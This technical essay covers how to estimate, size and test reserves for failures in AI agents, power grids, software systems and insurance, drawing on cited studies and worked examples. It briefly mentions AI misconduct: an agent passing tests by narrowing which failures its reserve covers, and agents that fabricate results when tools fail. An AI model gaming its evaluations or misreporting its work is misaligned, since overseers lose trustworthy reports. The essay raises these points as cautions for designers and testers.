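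A partial remedy is to mix the real system into the proposal. If half of all trials use the real system, no weight can exceed 2. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token, so any answer the real system could give remains possible. However, equal mixing at each token only caps the weight at 2 per token, so a 100-token answer could have a weight as high as 2¹⁰⁰. The tester should build proposals from several suspected causes and compare the resulting estimates.

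### Training an agent to place backups

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses importance sampling to teach an agent to hold a reserve in edge computing, where small servers near users run their software. In the single-user experiment, the user moves among nine access points, and at each step the agent decides where to run the user's service and whether to store a backup. The agent receives a penalty of 2–10 for delays, a similar penalty for moving the service, and an extra penalty for storing a backup. Servers fail in 1% of steps, and the penalty for a failure without a usable backup is 500.

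During training, the simulator sets the frequency of failures equal to their share of the total cost. Ignoring later costs, if an ordinary step costs about 5, ordinary steps contribute 0.99 × 5 and failures contribute 0.01 × 500, so about half of the simulated steps should be failures. Each simulated failure then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 when the agent updates its estimates.

The researchers compared importance-sampling training with training at the natural failure rate, training at that rate without the option of a backup, and training without failures or backups. They then ran each trained policy at the natural rate and averaged ten runs. The importance-sampling agent had the lowest cost during failures and overall, but a higher cost in ordinary steps because of its backups. Training at the natural rate also avoided the failure cost in some runs, but its results varied more. The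 pattern was similar for 13 users with separate services. When 100 users shared two services across two cities, a simple rule that placed copies in the most likely locations came second.

The weights cancel the exaggerated failure rate, so the agent optimizes the same expected reward as an ordinary agent, with no extra caution built in, but sees enough failures to learn how much they reduce that reward. The basic version provably converges to the best policy if the 1% figure is right and failures don't depend on the agent's actions.

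### Searching for the worst cases

Another approach is to look for failures directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) train an agent to steer a car around a track. At regular intervals, they simulate the current policy many times from a stored set of situations. They compare each result with the best one seen so far in similar situations, then restart training more often from the situations where the gap is largest. On one map, the car reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for an earlier method that also restarts from stored situations and 0.5 for standard training.

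Such a search helps repair a policy, but it doesn't measure risk. If an agent crashes in 50 of 1,000 situations that a tester chose for their difficulty, its crash rate in normal use could be far below 5%.

Splitting a failure into stages lets a tester look for failures and estimate their probability at the same time. Suppose a rover's battery falls below half on one trip in ten, below a quarter on one in ten of those, and to zero on one in ten of those, so the chance of an empty battery is one in 1,000. By saving runs that reach each stage and restarting from them, a tester can estimate each stage's probability from a few hundred runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to text by moving samples towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in a failure. The stages have to follow the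 real path to failure, and the calculations can add errors. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats a model's internal signals as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

### Extrapolating from moderate events

If moderate failures are fairly common, their sizes may indicate how often extreme ones will occur, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose failures demand more than 10 units once a month and more than 20 units once a year. At least two curves fit these figures exactly. If the frequency falls by the same factor with every extra 10 units, a demand above 50 occurs about once in 1,700 years. If the frequency falls by the same factor each time the demand doubles, a demand above 50 occurs about once in 27 years.

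Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested an extrapolation of this kind. They measured the chance that each test request produces a harmful answer, took the ten highest, and fitted a straight line relating −log(−log chance) to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a chance of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 100,000 has a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁷, or 2%.

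One study used samples of 100–1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000–90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on a normal curve underestimated it 72% of the time. The forecasting method assumes that test requests come from the same source as real ones.

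Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate in a different direction, from an exaggerated model in which failures are common back to the real one. They assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the two. With about 1,000 labelled samples per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. One of the others was 12% of the count, and another was five times too high. The evidence covers short pieces of code from one eight-billion-parameter model. No extrapolation can account for a cause that has left no trace in the data, such as a first lightning strike.

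### Pooled reserves and shared causes

Several agents can share a reserve if they are unlikely to need it on the same day. Their average total demand grows in proportion to their number, N. But if failures are independent, high and low demands partly cancel, so the typical swing around the average grows only with √N. The part of the reserve that covers those swings therefore also grows roughly with √N.

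In the running example, ten agents with separate reserves would hold 40 units in total, while a shared reserve needs only five under the marginal rule. For 100 agents, the shared reserve is 13 units instead of 400, provided that any unit can reach any agent.

If one cause makes all 100 agents fail together with the same demand, the saving disappears and the pool needs 400 units again. A partly shared cause is easier to overlook. Suppose each agent still fails on one day in 200, but one in ten of its failures comes from an event that hits all the agents. That event happens once in 2,000 days and requires 300 units on average. The marginal rule still gives a pool of 13, because a unit held only for the shared event would prevent an average loss of 0.3 a day but give up 1 in routine reward. If each unit of reward is worth a dollar, the owner loses about $172,000 roughly once every five and a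 half years, which is almost six months of the fleet's routine earnings. An owner who can't survive that loss needs a tail measure or a separate limit for shared events.

Large fleets also make the data look better than they are. After 200 days, 100 agents have 20,000 agent-days of experience, and if none includes a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.00015 per agent-day. But a cause that hits every agent at once has had only 200 chances to appear, so its bound is still 0.015 per day. A 200-day record contains no shared event 90% of the time.

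### How to test a reserve

These methods estimate how often a reserve will be needed. Whether it works is a separate question, and the most direct way to find out is to cause the failure. A test can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the failure, the number of units the reserve must supply, and the longest acceptable shortfall and recovery time.
2. Run the agent at least twice without a fault, to measure its normal performance and how much that varies.
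3. Inject one fault at a chosen moment while routine work continues at full load.
4. Draw the whole promised reserve for as long as a real failure would need it.
5. Record when the agent noticed, how much arrived, the shortfall, the time until normal work resumed and the time needed to refill the reserve.
6. Repeat the same faults after every change to the policy, the model or its tools.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses a similar design for language-model agents that call software tools. It scores noticing, replanning, recovery and repeated calls separately, and compares each agent's recovery with its own performance without a fault. Without that comparison, an agent that would have failed anyway might look fragile. *ANI-Gamut* replays identical faults across versions so that differences between them don't come from luck.

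Some faults should produce an error message and others a plausible but wrong result, which is harder to catch. Some should be brief and others lasting. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times. Retries can get past a brief fault, but they only use up the reserve when the tool has failed permanently. Testers should also combine faults. In a benchmark cited by *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an agent designed to reflect on its mistakes was less robust under combined stress than a simpler one.

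One successful drill is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that it takes about 45 consecutive tests without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. When a full drill is expensive, a team can run most tests in a copy of the system and test live only the parts that the copy can't reproduce.

### A simulated score is not a loss

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) combine fault injection with a risk score. They trace how a fault moves through an agent, for example from a corrupted sensor through delayed computation to an unsafe movement. The score multiplies ratings for frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and amplification, then divides the product by the effectiveness of the controls, which is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance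 with them.

A simulation study ran 5,000 trajectories for each of two cases over a 0.75-second window. For a warehouse robot, the controls cut the chance of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%, and the average score was 2,553,038. For an agent that processes loan documents, the chance fell from about 30% to 22%, and the average score was 954,231. Weakening detection or response raised the robot's score the most.

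The researchers state that the scores are "not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units". A designer therefore can't compare them with the routine reward from an idle unit, and the robot's higher score doesn't mean that its expected loss is 2.7 times as large. The faults also occur in a mathematical model with settings supplied by experts, not in a working robot or bank. Running more trajectories would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct those settings. The framework can help a team decide which control to test first, but the team has to size the reserve from measured shortfalls and costs.

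### Reserves that exist only on paper

Some reserves appear in a plan or on a dashboard but would be missing in a failure. The warning signs include:

- The backup depends on the same server, provider, password or power supply as the main system. Siew and colleagues charge the full failure cost when a backup sits on the same server as the service it protects.
- Nobody has drawn the full amount under load since the last change to the agent.
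- Two teams count the same units, or a pool's size assumes independence that nobody has checked.
- Routine work can borrow from the reserve without permission, and the reported figure is an average over the day instead of the lowest point.
- Releasing the reserve requires an approval that takes longer than the failure allows.
- Tests cover only faults that announce themselves, so nobody knows whether the agent would notice a silent one.
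- The owner reports how much is in reserve but not how much could be delivered to where a failure happens.
- After a drill, nobody measured how long the reserve took to refill.

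## When the agent's behaviour changes the failure rate

In the running example so far, a failure strikes on one day in 200 whatever the agent does. Endogenous failures, which depend on the agent's own actions, can arise in several ways:

- Load or wear makes a failure more likely. A machine that always runs near its limit breaks down more often.
- The action changes how large the failure is. An agent that buys everything from one supplier doesn't make that supplier more likely to close, but it loses more if that happens.
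- One incident makes the next more likely. A tired crew repairs one fault in a hurry and leaves another behind.

A reserve can affect how likely a failure is, how much damage it does, or both. Cash pays for a repair but doesn't keep the machine from breaking. Idle capacity can reduce the damage and also make a breakdown less likely, because equipment under less strain lasts longer. A reserve can also raise the risk of failure, as when an agent comes to depend on a backup.

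### A unit that prevents failures

Suppose that each failure in the running example also costs a fixed 400 for repairs, and that the chance of a failure depends on how many units are in use:

p = 0.005 × (units in use / 6)³.

With six units in use and four in reserve, the chance is still one in 200. It rises quickly as the agent works harder.

| Units in reserve | Average days between failures | Expected loss per failure | Daily return if p stayed at 1 in 200 | True daily return |
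|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 1,120 | 2.4 | −5.27 |
| 3 | 126 | 760 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 200 | 520 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 346 | 400 | 3 | 3.84 |
| 6 | 675 | 400 | 2 | 3.41 |

An agent that treats the probability as fixed holds four units, but five are better. The marginal rule needs a second term to show why. Write L(r) for the expected loss per failure with r units in reserve, and p(r) for the probability. One more unit is worth holding if

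p(r) × [L(r) − L(r + 1)] + [p(r) − p(r + 1)] × L(r + 1) > h.

The first part is the damage the unit prevents when a failure occurs, and the second is the value of fewer failures. For the fifth unit they are 0.6 and 0.84, which together exceed the 1 it would earn in routine work. A sixth unit would never be needed in a failure. It would still save 0.56 a day by reducing strain, but that isn't quite enough to justify keeping it in reserve.

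### Why learning from experience can stop at the wrong reserve

An operator who doesn't know the formula might start with five units and count failures. Failures come once in 346 days, so the third unit seems to prevent a loss of 1.04 a day and the fourth only 0.69. The operator cuts the reserve to three. Failures now come once in 126 days, so the fourth unit seems to prevent a loss of 1.9 a day, and the operator puts it back. At four units, failures come once in 200 days, the marginal rule again gives four, and the operator stays there. Each decision was right for the failure rate at the time, but a reserve of four loses 0.44 a day compared with five.

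Starting more cautiously makes the path worse. With six units in reserve, failures are so rare that even the first unit seems worth only 0.89, so the operator cuts the reserve to zero. The system then loses about 41 a day until the operator notices that failures now come every six weeks.

Performative reinforcement learning studies agents whose policy changes the environment they learn from. Write M(π) for the environment that policy π produces, and V(π′, M) for the expected return of a policy π′ in an environment M. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces:

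V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′.

An optimal policy is the best when each alternative is judged in the environment that the alternative would produce:

V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′.

In the example, four units are stable and five are optimal. The operator retrains on fresh data, which can at best find a stable policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work in the field aimed only for stability, even though a stable policy can be worse than the optimal one and more retraining won't close the gap.

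Their own algorithm estimates the effect of a change by trying it:

1. Move the policy slightly in a random direction, and make a second version that moves the same distance the other way.
2. Run both versions and compare their returns. Each runs in the environment it produces, so the comparison includes the reaction that ordinary retraining ignores.
3. Repeat for other directions, then take a step towards the policy that the comparisons favour.

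Chen and Huang are the first to prove that this comes as close as desired to an optimal policy in polynomial time. They assume that the environment reacts smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that a bonus for random actions outweighs the environment's reaction.

These assumptions fit rare failures poorly because the agent seldom visits the failure states. According to their formula, if the agent visits the least common state half as often, the proof holds only for reactions up to about a quarter as strong. The bonus also changes the goal, and a large bonus rewards the agent for varying its reserve at random even when a steady reserve would be better.

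### When no single policy is stable

There may be no stable policy. Suppose failures occur on one day in 400 if the agent holds at least five units in reserve and on one day in 100 if it holds fewer. An operator who sees few failures at five units cuts the reserve to two, then sees more failures and returns to five, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the agent draw one policy at random for each run from a mixture of all the policies it has used. Mandal proves that, as the agent keeps updating its policy, this mixture approaches local stability however abruptly the environment reacts. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

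Local stability means that small changes to the policies would not have helped in the environments the agent met. Larger changes might have, as a simplified version of Mandal's example shows. An agent must survive two stages, choosing between actions 1 and 2 at each. One action is safe at both stages and the other is fatal, and the environment makes fatal whichever action leaves the agent's policy worse off. If the agent's policies are all close to tossing a coin, it can meet both cases equally often and survive about a quarter of the time. Always using action 1 at just one stage would not change average survival, which would rise to a half when action 1 is safe and drop to zero when it is fatal. Always using action 1 at both stages would have doubled average survival to a half.

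A mixture is globally stable if no other policy, however different, would have done better in the same environments. But even global stability doesn't measure what would happen if the agent switched policies. In the example, the environment would make action 1 fatal if the agent committed to it.

Mandal also shows that if the agent's behaviour changes the transition probabilities by at most a small amount ε, an algorithm can approach global stability, but an error of up to γε/(1 − γ)³ may remain. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total return can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. In the running example, the failure probability changes by about 0.02, which is far above that limit. The theory shows what retraining can't guarantee, but it doesn't yet give an operator a reliable way to set a reserve.

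### Decisions that change what a reserve must cover

Power engineers call this problem decision-dependent uncertainty. *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2025) explains that a decision can change the probabilities of outcomes, determine whether an uncertain quantity matters, or affect when the operator learns its value.

The same reserve percentage can hold back different amounts of a wind turbine's power, depending on how the rule applies it. Suppose a 2 MW turbine has to keep 15% in reserve, and the wind is strong enough to produce 1 MW. Capping output at 85% of the turbine's maximum, or 1.7 MW, holds nothing back. Reserving a fixed 15% of the maximum holds back 0.3 MW, and reserving 15% of what the wind allows holds back 0.15 MW. The three reserves also vary differently with the wind.

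Using a reserve can also make it less dependable. Some grid operators pay households for permission to turn down their air conditioners. In *Chance-Constrained Generic Energy Storage Operations under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Qi, Pinson and colleagues (2022) note that customers are less likely to respond when requests are frequent, large or long, and that uncomfortable customers may override the control. An operator who plans with last year's response rate but doubles the number of requests will probably get a smaller reduction in demand than expected.

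Decision-dependent optimisation accounts for how a decision changes the risks being planned for. *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou, 2026) applies it to wind power. Suppose a wind farm is forecast to produce 100 MW but could produce 30 MW less or 20 MW more. If the operator schedules the full 100 MW a day ahead, the grid needs 30 MW of upward reserve, which can add power, and 20 MW of downward reserve, which can remove it. If the operator schedules only 90 MW, output could be 20 MW below the schedule or 30 MW above it, so the grid needs 10 MW less upward reserve and 10 MW more downward reserve.

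The operator can also leave some of the need unmet and pay a penalty. Both decisions change the range of errors that the reserve must cover. Standard algorithms collect worst-case scenarios one at a time and require the schedule to survive all of them, but a scenario that is possible under one schedule may be impossible under the next. Zhang and colleagues show that these algorithms can therefore return schedules that are unsafe or needlessly expensive.

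Van Caelenberg and colleagues avoid this by describing each error as a position within its range, such as the top or the bottom, instead of as a number of megawatts. The top of the range remains a meaningful scenario when a decision moves it. Their method then works as follows:

1. Choose the cheapest schedule for power, reserves and wind cuts that survives the scenarios collected so far.
2. Search for the combination of tops and bottoms across the grid that this schedule handles worst.
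3. If the reserves can't handle it without overloading a line, add it to the collection and start again. Otherwise stop.

They tested the method on a 29-node model of Great Britain's grid for every hour of 2023. Checking every combination of tops and bottoms in advance would be impractical, because 29 nodes have more than 500 million. They compared the method with an approximate one called inscribed boxes, which counts the power flows that reserves add to a crowded line but not the flows that relieve it. Both methods met the same amount of reserve demand in all but one hour. Energy and reserve costs were higher with the approximate method, by about 1.1% on average, or £11,500 an hour, and by up to 17% in a single hour.

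Most of the saving came from cheaper generation. One line between a windy area and the rest of the grid was full about 96% of the time, and the approximate method kept much more of its capacity free for reserves. The new method accounted for the fact that lowering output in the windy area while raising it elsewhere would relieve the line. To make such shifts possible, it bought slightly more upward reserve than required in 611 hours.

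But both methods let decisions change the range of errors, so the 1.1% shows the value of modelling the network better, not of modelling the dependence. At a penalty of £5,000 per megawatt, both schedules also incurred about £5.24 million an hour for unmet downward reserve, equivalent to around 1,050 MW. This was over 80% of the total cost, and almost all of it came from two windy nodes. At one of them, the optimiser left the whole need unmet in 65% of hours, so in those hours its schedule only had to work there for an error of zero. The wind farms would have to handle any other errors themselves. An agent that can choose which failures its reserve must cover may technically pass every test by covering fewer of them, so the report should include the uncovered part alongside the reserve.

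### Outages that outlast their cause

In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance causes a system to break down, and the system stays broken after the disturbance has passed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs et al., 2025) describes a simple case called a retry storm.

In a simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5, so it has 5% of its capacity to spare. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds sends its request again, up to three times. A spike raises the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and then the load returns to 9.5. Without retries, a full queue of 100 requests would drain in about 200 seconds. With retries, the queue is still full 600 seconds after the spike ends.

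The queue stays full because of a feedback loop. Once more than about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes over nine seconds to reach the front, and by then the client has sent it again. Retries can raise the normal 9.5 requests a second to as many as 38. The server is as busy as ever, but it is processing requests that clients have given up on. After the spike ends and the extra customers leave, the retries alone keep the queue full.

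Recovery therefore takes more spare capacity than normal operation does. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second after the spike, the server soon recovered. The expected recovery time rose sharply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests, even though designers add queues to absorb bursts of demand.

Their formal model tracks how many requests are at the server, how many are waiting to be retried, and how fast each number rises or falls. Because this simple model leaves out much of the real system, they adjust its settings until it matches short simulation runs. In the example, the best fit used 9.43 requests a second instead of 9.5, and a timeout of 10.54 seconds instead of 9. With the adjusted model, finding which settings risk a lasting outage takes milliseconds, and estimating recovery times takes from minutes to a few hours. The researchers also prove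 that a full queue in the model will eventually drain, though this may take far longer than any customer will wait.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom of a fault in which parts of a system each try to restore their own balance but upset each other's. Clients protect themselves by retrying and the server does its job by answering every message, but together these behaviours overload the server. In their example, the server handles 35 requests per step, 30 new ones arrive, and clients repeat unanswered requests every four steps. A backlog of 20 unanswered requests therefore adds five retries per step, which uses all the spare capacity. The system recovers from a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the backlog keeps growing.

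These researchers prefer changing the order of work to the usual response of cutting the load. If clients wait longer after each failed attempt, the retry storm can't sustain itself, although some answers take longer. Putting original requests ahead of retries can eliminate the failure without that delay. This is consistent with Alvaro and colleagues, because better scheduling keeps a system from getting stuck, while limiting new requests rescues one that is already stuck.

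Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an incident on a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A monitor that tracked only long delays and lost requests could have missed it. They designed a new controller for the servers and proved that it recovers from the kinds of shocks they considered, but the proof doesn't cover other kinds.

### When preventing small failures makes large ones worse

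Failures can also change the system over years. The best-known example is the OPA model of power cuts, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSerc and the University of Alaska. Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, summarise how it works:

1. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and the operator adds generating capacity when the margin over demand falls to 20%.
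2. Each day, any line may fail by chance. The power it carried moves to other lines, and an overloaded line may fail too.
3. The model redirects the power again until no more lines fail. If customers lose more than a tiny share of their supply, it counts as a blackout.
4. The next day, the operator repairs the lines that failed or were overloaded and increases their capacity.

Growing demand pushes the simulated grid towards its limits, and upgrades after each blackout move it away from them, so the grid settles near the point where one failure can spread widely. Physicists call this self-organised criticality and often illustrate it with a pile of sand that grows until it slides.

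Small blackouts are useful in this model because they lead to upgrades. If the operator suppresses them without strengthening the grid, lines can run closer to their limits until a larger blackout occurs. Newman, Carreras and colleagues found in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* that efforts to prevent small blackouts sometimes made large ones more frequent. In other cases, blackouts of all sizes became rarer but the ratio of large to small stayed the same.

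Carreras and colleagues added sudden bursts of demand to a simulated grid of 400 nodes and 617 lines, and let smart appliances postpone those bursts when total demand was high. This moved demand to hours when the grid was under less strain. When the bursts were small, there were about as many blackouts as with no bursts, and large blackouts did not become more likely. With larger bursts, blackouts increased even when the appliances postponed demand, but there were still fewer than when they didn't.

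The evidence that real grids behave like the model is disputed. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, studied 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. They argue that the gaps between blackouts in a self-organised critical system should be exponentially distributed, but that the data contain too many long gaps to fit this. About 30% of the blackouts happened in July and August, although earlier researchers had reported no seasonal pattern.

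Weron and Simonsen's findings weaken the sandpile explanation more than the warning about small blackouts. A failure rate that changes with the seasons would produce more long gaps, and OPA's daily timing could be inaccurate even if upgrades do follow failures, as the model assumes. They also confirm that large blackouts are common enough to account for more of the total risk than small ones. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) later defended the critical-system view using a different model, a real grid layout and blackout data. It also found that proactive maintenance could suppress large blackouts.

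If only small failures prompt maintenance or a larger reserve, preventing them removes the prompt. An operator can avoid this problem without settling the dispute by scheduling maintenance according to load, wear or near misses, so that it continues when failures become rare.

### When one incident leads to another

A Hawkes process is a simple model of incidents that cause more incidents. The rate at time t is

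rate(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the ordinary rate and the sum covers all past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at rate β. On average, an incident directly causes α/β others. If ordinary failures come once in 200 days and each causes half a further failure on average, the long-run rate is one in 100 days. An operator who counts failures will get that average right but may still assume that they come separately. If the reserve takes a week to refill, the second failure in a cluster may find it empty.

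In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this model to AI agents. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result then distorts its next diagnosis. They cite an experiment in which inserting earlier mistakes into a language model's context made its later steps less accurate, though the tested versions that reason before answering did not show this effect.

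To see whether such chains occur in practice, the researchers studied two sets of records. The first covered coding sessions from five software projects, including 78 sessions with 52 incidents held out for testing. Adding the incident history improved predictions of when incidents would happen by 10 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3 to 17.6), which is equivalent to raising the predicted probability of each observed incident by about 21% on average. The second set covered 950 test runs with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions, and adding history improved those predictions too.

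This is moderate evidence that incidents cluster, but weaker evidence that one causes the next, because a hard task can produce several errors even if none of them leads to another. The researchers allowed for differences between projects, session ages and other conditions, but their labels were provisional and they had tried other model designs before choosing this one.

They then simulated a supervisor who decides when a person should take over from the AI. The person costs more but makes better decisions and can put effort into checking, which in the simulation makes one incident less likely to lead to another. The AI is cheaper but does not take into account the incidents it causes. A learning algorithm receives the quality of the project and a fading record of past incidents, and sets how urgently to switch control. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

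| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without the timing of incidents | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The value of switching depended on good information. Without the timing of past incidents, a supervisor who started with the person in control did worse than one who never handed over control. The strength of the links between incidents mattered even more. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time with links half as strong as in the main test, 46% at the standard strength, and 74% with links 50% stronger. Raising the fixed cost of the person's time from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it cut the person's share of time in control from 76% to 14%.

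The simulation assumes that checking works and that the supervisor sees each incident promptly. If detection takes longer, incidents can build up before anyone reacts, and the researchers suggest steady supervision may then be worth more. They also exclude emergencies from the method, because the supervisor controls only how soon a switch is likely, not the exact moment.

### What to record and what to vary

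Ordinary records can give the wrong impression of how a reserve affects failures. If an agent holds more in reserve when a storm is coming, the records will show more failures on days with large reserves. The agent also learns nothing about the failure rate at reserves it has never held. To separate cause from coincidence, the operator should record:

- The load, the reserve and the reason for choosing them, before the outcome is known.
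- Outside conditions that could affect both the reserve and the failures, such as weather, demand and task difficulty.
- Near misses and signs of strain, such as temperature, queue length or timeouts, which are much more common than failures.
- When each incident began, when someone noticed it, and what happened just before, with retries counted separately from new requests.

The operator should also vary the reserve at random, within safe limits. Comparing returns directly would take too long, since in the extended running example an operator would need about 43,000 days at each of four and five units before the expected difference in return was twice its standard error. Comparing failure rates would take about 7,100 days at each level, because the size of each loss no longer adds noise. Comparing four units with six would take only about 2,100 days at each level, because the failure rates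 are further apart. A fleet of 100 agents, half at each level, could gather that much experience in six weeks if their failures are independent.

This last test also does not reduce the average reward, because six units earn as much as four. It is usually safer to experiment with more reserve than with less. If the operator needs to test a smaller reserve, it should start with a few agents, remove one unit at a time and decide beforehand which warning signs will end the test.

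Each reserve level has to stay in place long enough for its effects to appear. Wear may take months to build up, so changing the reserve every day would mix the effects of different levels. Retry storms need a different test, because a system can seem to work normally until the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining. Operators should look for that point in a simulator or an isolated copy of the system, by applying short surges at different loads and checking whether it recovers.

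Estimates from large reserves may not apply to small ones. In the example, a straight line through the failure rates at four and six units would predict a 1.2% chance of failure per day with no reserve, but the true figure is 2.3%.

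## When to hold, spend and rebuild a reserve

In the running example, idle units don't carry over to the next day, so the agent faces the same decision every morning and the same reserve size works every day. Battery charge, spare parts and cash do carry over, so whatever the agent spends today is unavailable tomorrow. The right amount to hold then depends on how much is left and how long it has to last.

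Suppose an agent has one stored unit and 30 days to go. It can spend the unit on a routine task that earns 10, or keep it for a failure, which happens on one day in 200 and causes a loss of 600 if the unit is gone. Spending the unit on the first morning gives up protection worth about 84 over the month, compared with 3 on the last morning. The agent should therefore keep the unit for 29 days and spend it on the 30th. To follow this rule, the agent has to observe both the date, so that it knows when the last day has come, and its stock, so that it doesn't plan to spend a unit that a failure has already used up.

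The agent's state should include both the reserve left and the time left. The drone model in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) tracks the charge left in each drone and the time left on each task. If a drone lacks the energy to get back to base, the mission counts as a failure even when every task is finished.

### De Finetti's dividend problem

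Insurance offers a simple model of this choice. In 1957, Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurer should pay out its surplus, the money it has beyond what it owes. Payouts are the routine reward, and the surplus the insurer keeps is the reserve. If the surplus falls below zero, the insurer is ruined and the payouts stop. The insurer aims to maximise the expected total of discounted payouts before ruin. As Loeffen (2008) recounts in *On Optimality of the Barrier Strategy in de Finetti's Dividend Problem*, de Finetti solved the case where the surplus moves up or down by one unit at a time. The best policy there is to pay out everything above a fixed level, called a barrier, and nothing below it.

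The barrier is easy to derive for a surplus with steady growth and random noise. Let μ be the average growth per year (the drift), σ the volatility of the noise, δ the discount rate, and V(x) the value of all future payouts when the surplus is x.

1. Paying out one unit earns 1 now, while keeping it raises the value of future payouts by V′(x). The insurer should keep the unit as long as V′(x) is above 1. This is the marginal rule again, with V′(x) as the value of one more unit in reserve.
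2. Below the barrier the insurer pays nothing, so the expected growth in V must make up for discounting: (σ²/2)V″ + μV′ = δV.
3. With no surplus there are no future payouts, so V(0) = 0. At the best barrier b, V′(b) = 1 and V″(b) = 0.
4. Solving these equations gives

b = (σ²/D) log[(D + μ)/(D − μ)], where D = √(μ² + 2δσ²).

*The W,Z scale functions kit for first passage problems* (2017) includes this formula. With a drift of 1, a volatility of 2 and a discount rate of 0.05, the barrier is about 8.4. It falls to about 5.7 at a discount rate of 0.10, because a less patient insurer gives up less today to protect later payouts.

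### An optimal policy that ends in ruin

In *Optimality of Refraction Strategies for a Constrained Dividend Problem* (2018), Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues point out that an insurer following the optimal barrier is certain to be ruined eventually, which they call undesirable. The payouts keep the surplus from rising above 8.4. Every year there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out, and over enough years one will. If the insurer started at 8.4 and never paid its owners anything, the chance of ruin would be only about 1.5%, since the surplus would usually grow out of danger.

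The policy is still optimal for discounted payouts because ruin takes about 121 years on average, and at a 5% discount rate a payout that far away has about 0.2% of its full weight. The table shows the results of other barriers for an insurer that starts with a surplus of 8.4. The last column gives the extra cost of ruin at which each barrier becomes the best choice.

| Barrier | Discounted payouts | Expected years to ruin | Cost of ruin that justifies it |
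|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 17.7 | 28 | – |
| 8.4 | 20.0 | 121 | 0 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 284 | 21 |
| 12 | 18.2 | 786 | 88 |

Raising the barrier from 8.4 to 10 reduces the payouts by 2.5% but more than doubles the insurer's expected life. An owner who cares at all about survival for its own sake should probably accept that trade.

Junca and colleagues build this concern into the problem by limiting the average of e^(−qτ), where τ is the time of ruin and q is the discount rate. This average is near 1 if ruin tends to come soon and near 0 if it tends to come late. The Lagrange multiplier on the limit acts as a penalty for ruin. For one standard model of insurance claims, *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) proves that every sufficiently high barrier is optimal for exactly one value of the multiplier. In the example, choosing a barrier of 12 amounts to treating ruin as an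 extra loss of 88, more than four times the value of all future payouts.

A limit like this postpones ruin, but any fixed barrier still leads to it eventually. Capping the rate of payouts can make ruin avoidable. In the model that Junca and colleagues study, the insurer's best rule is to pay out at the maximum allowed rate when its surplus is above a threshold and nothing when it is below. If the surplus grows by 1 a year before payouts and the cap is 0.8, the surplus still grows by 0.2 a year while the insurer pays, so ruin may never come. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on how quickly routine work may draw down a reserve.

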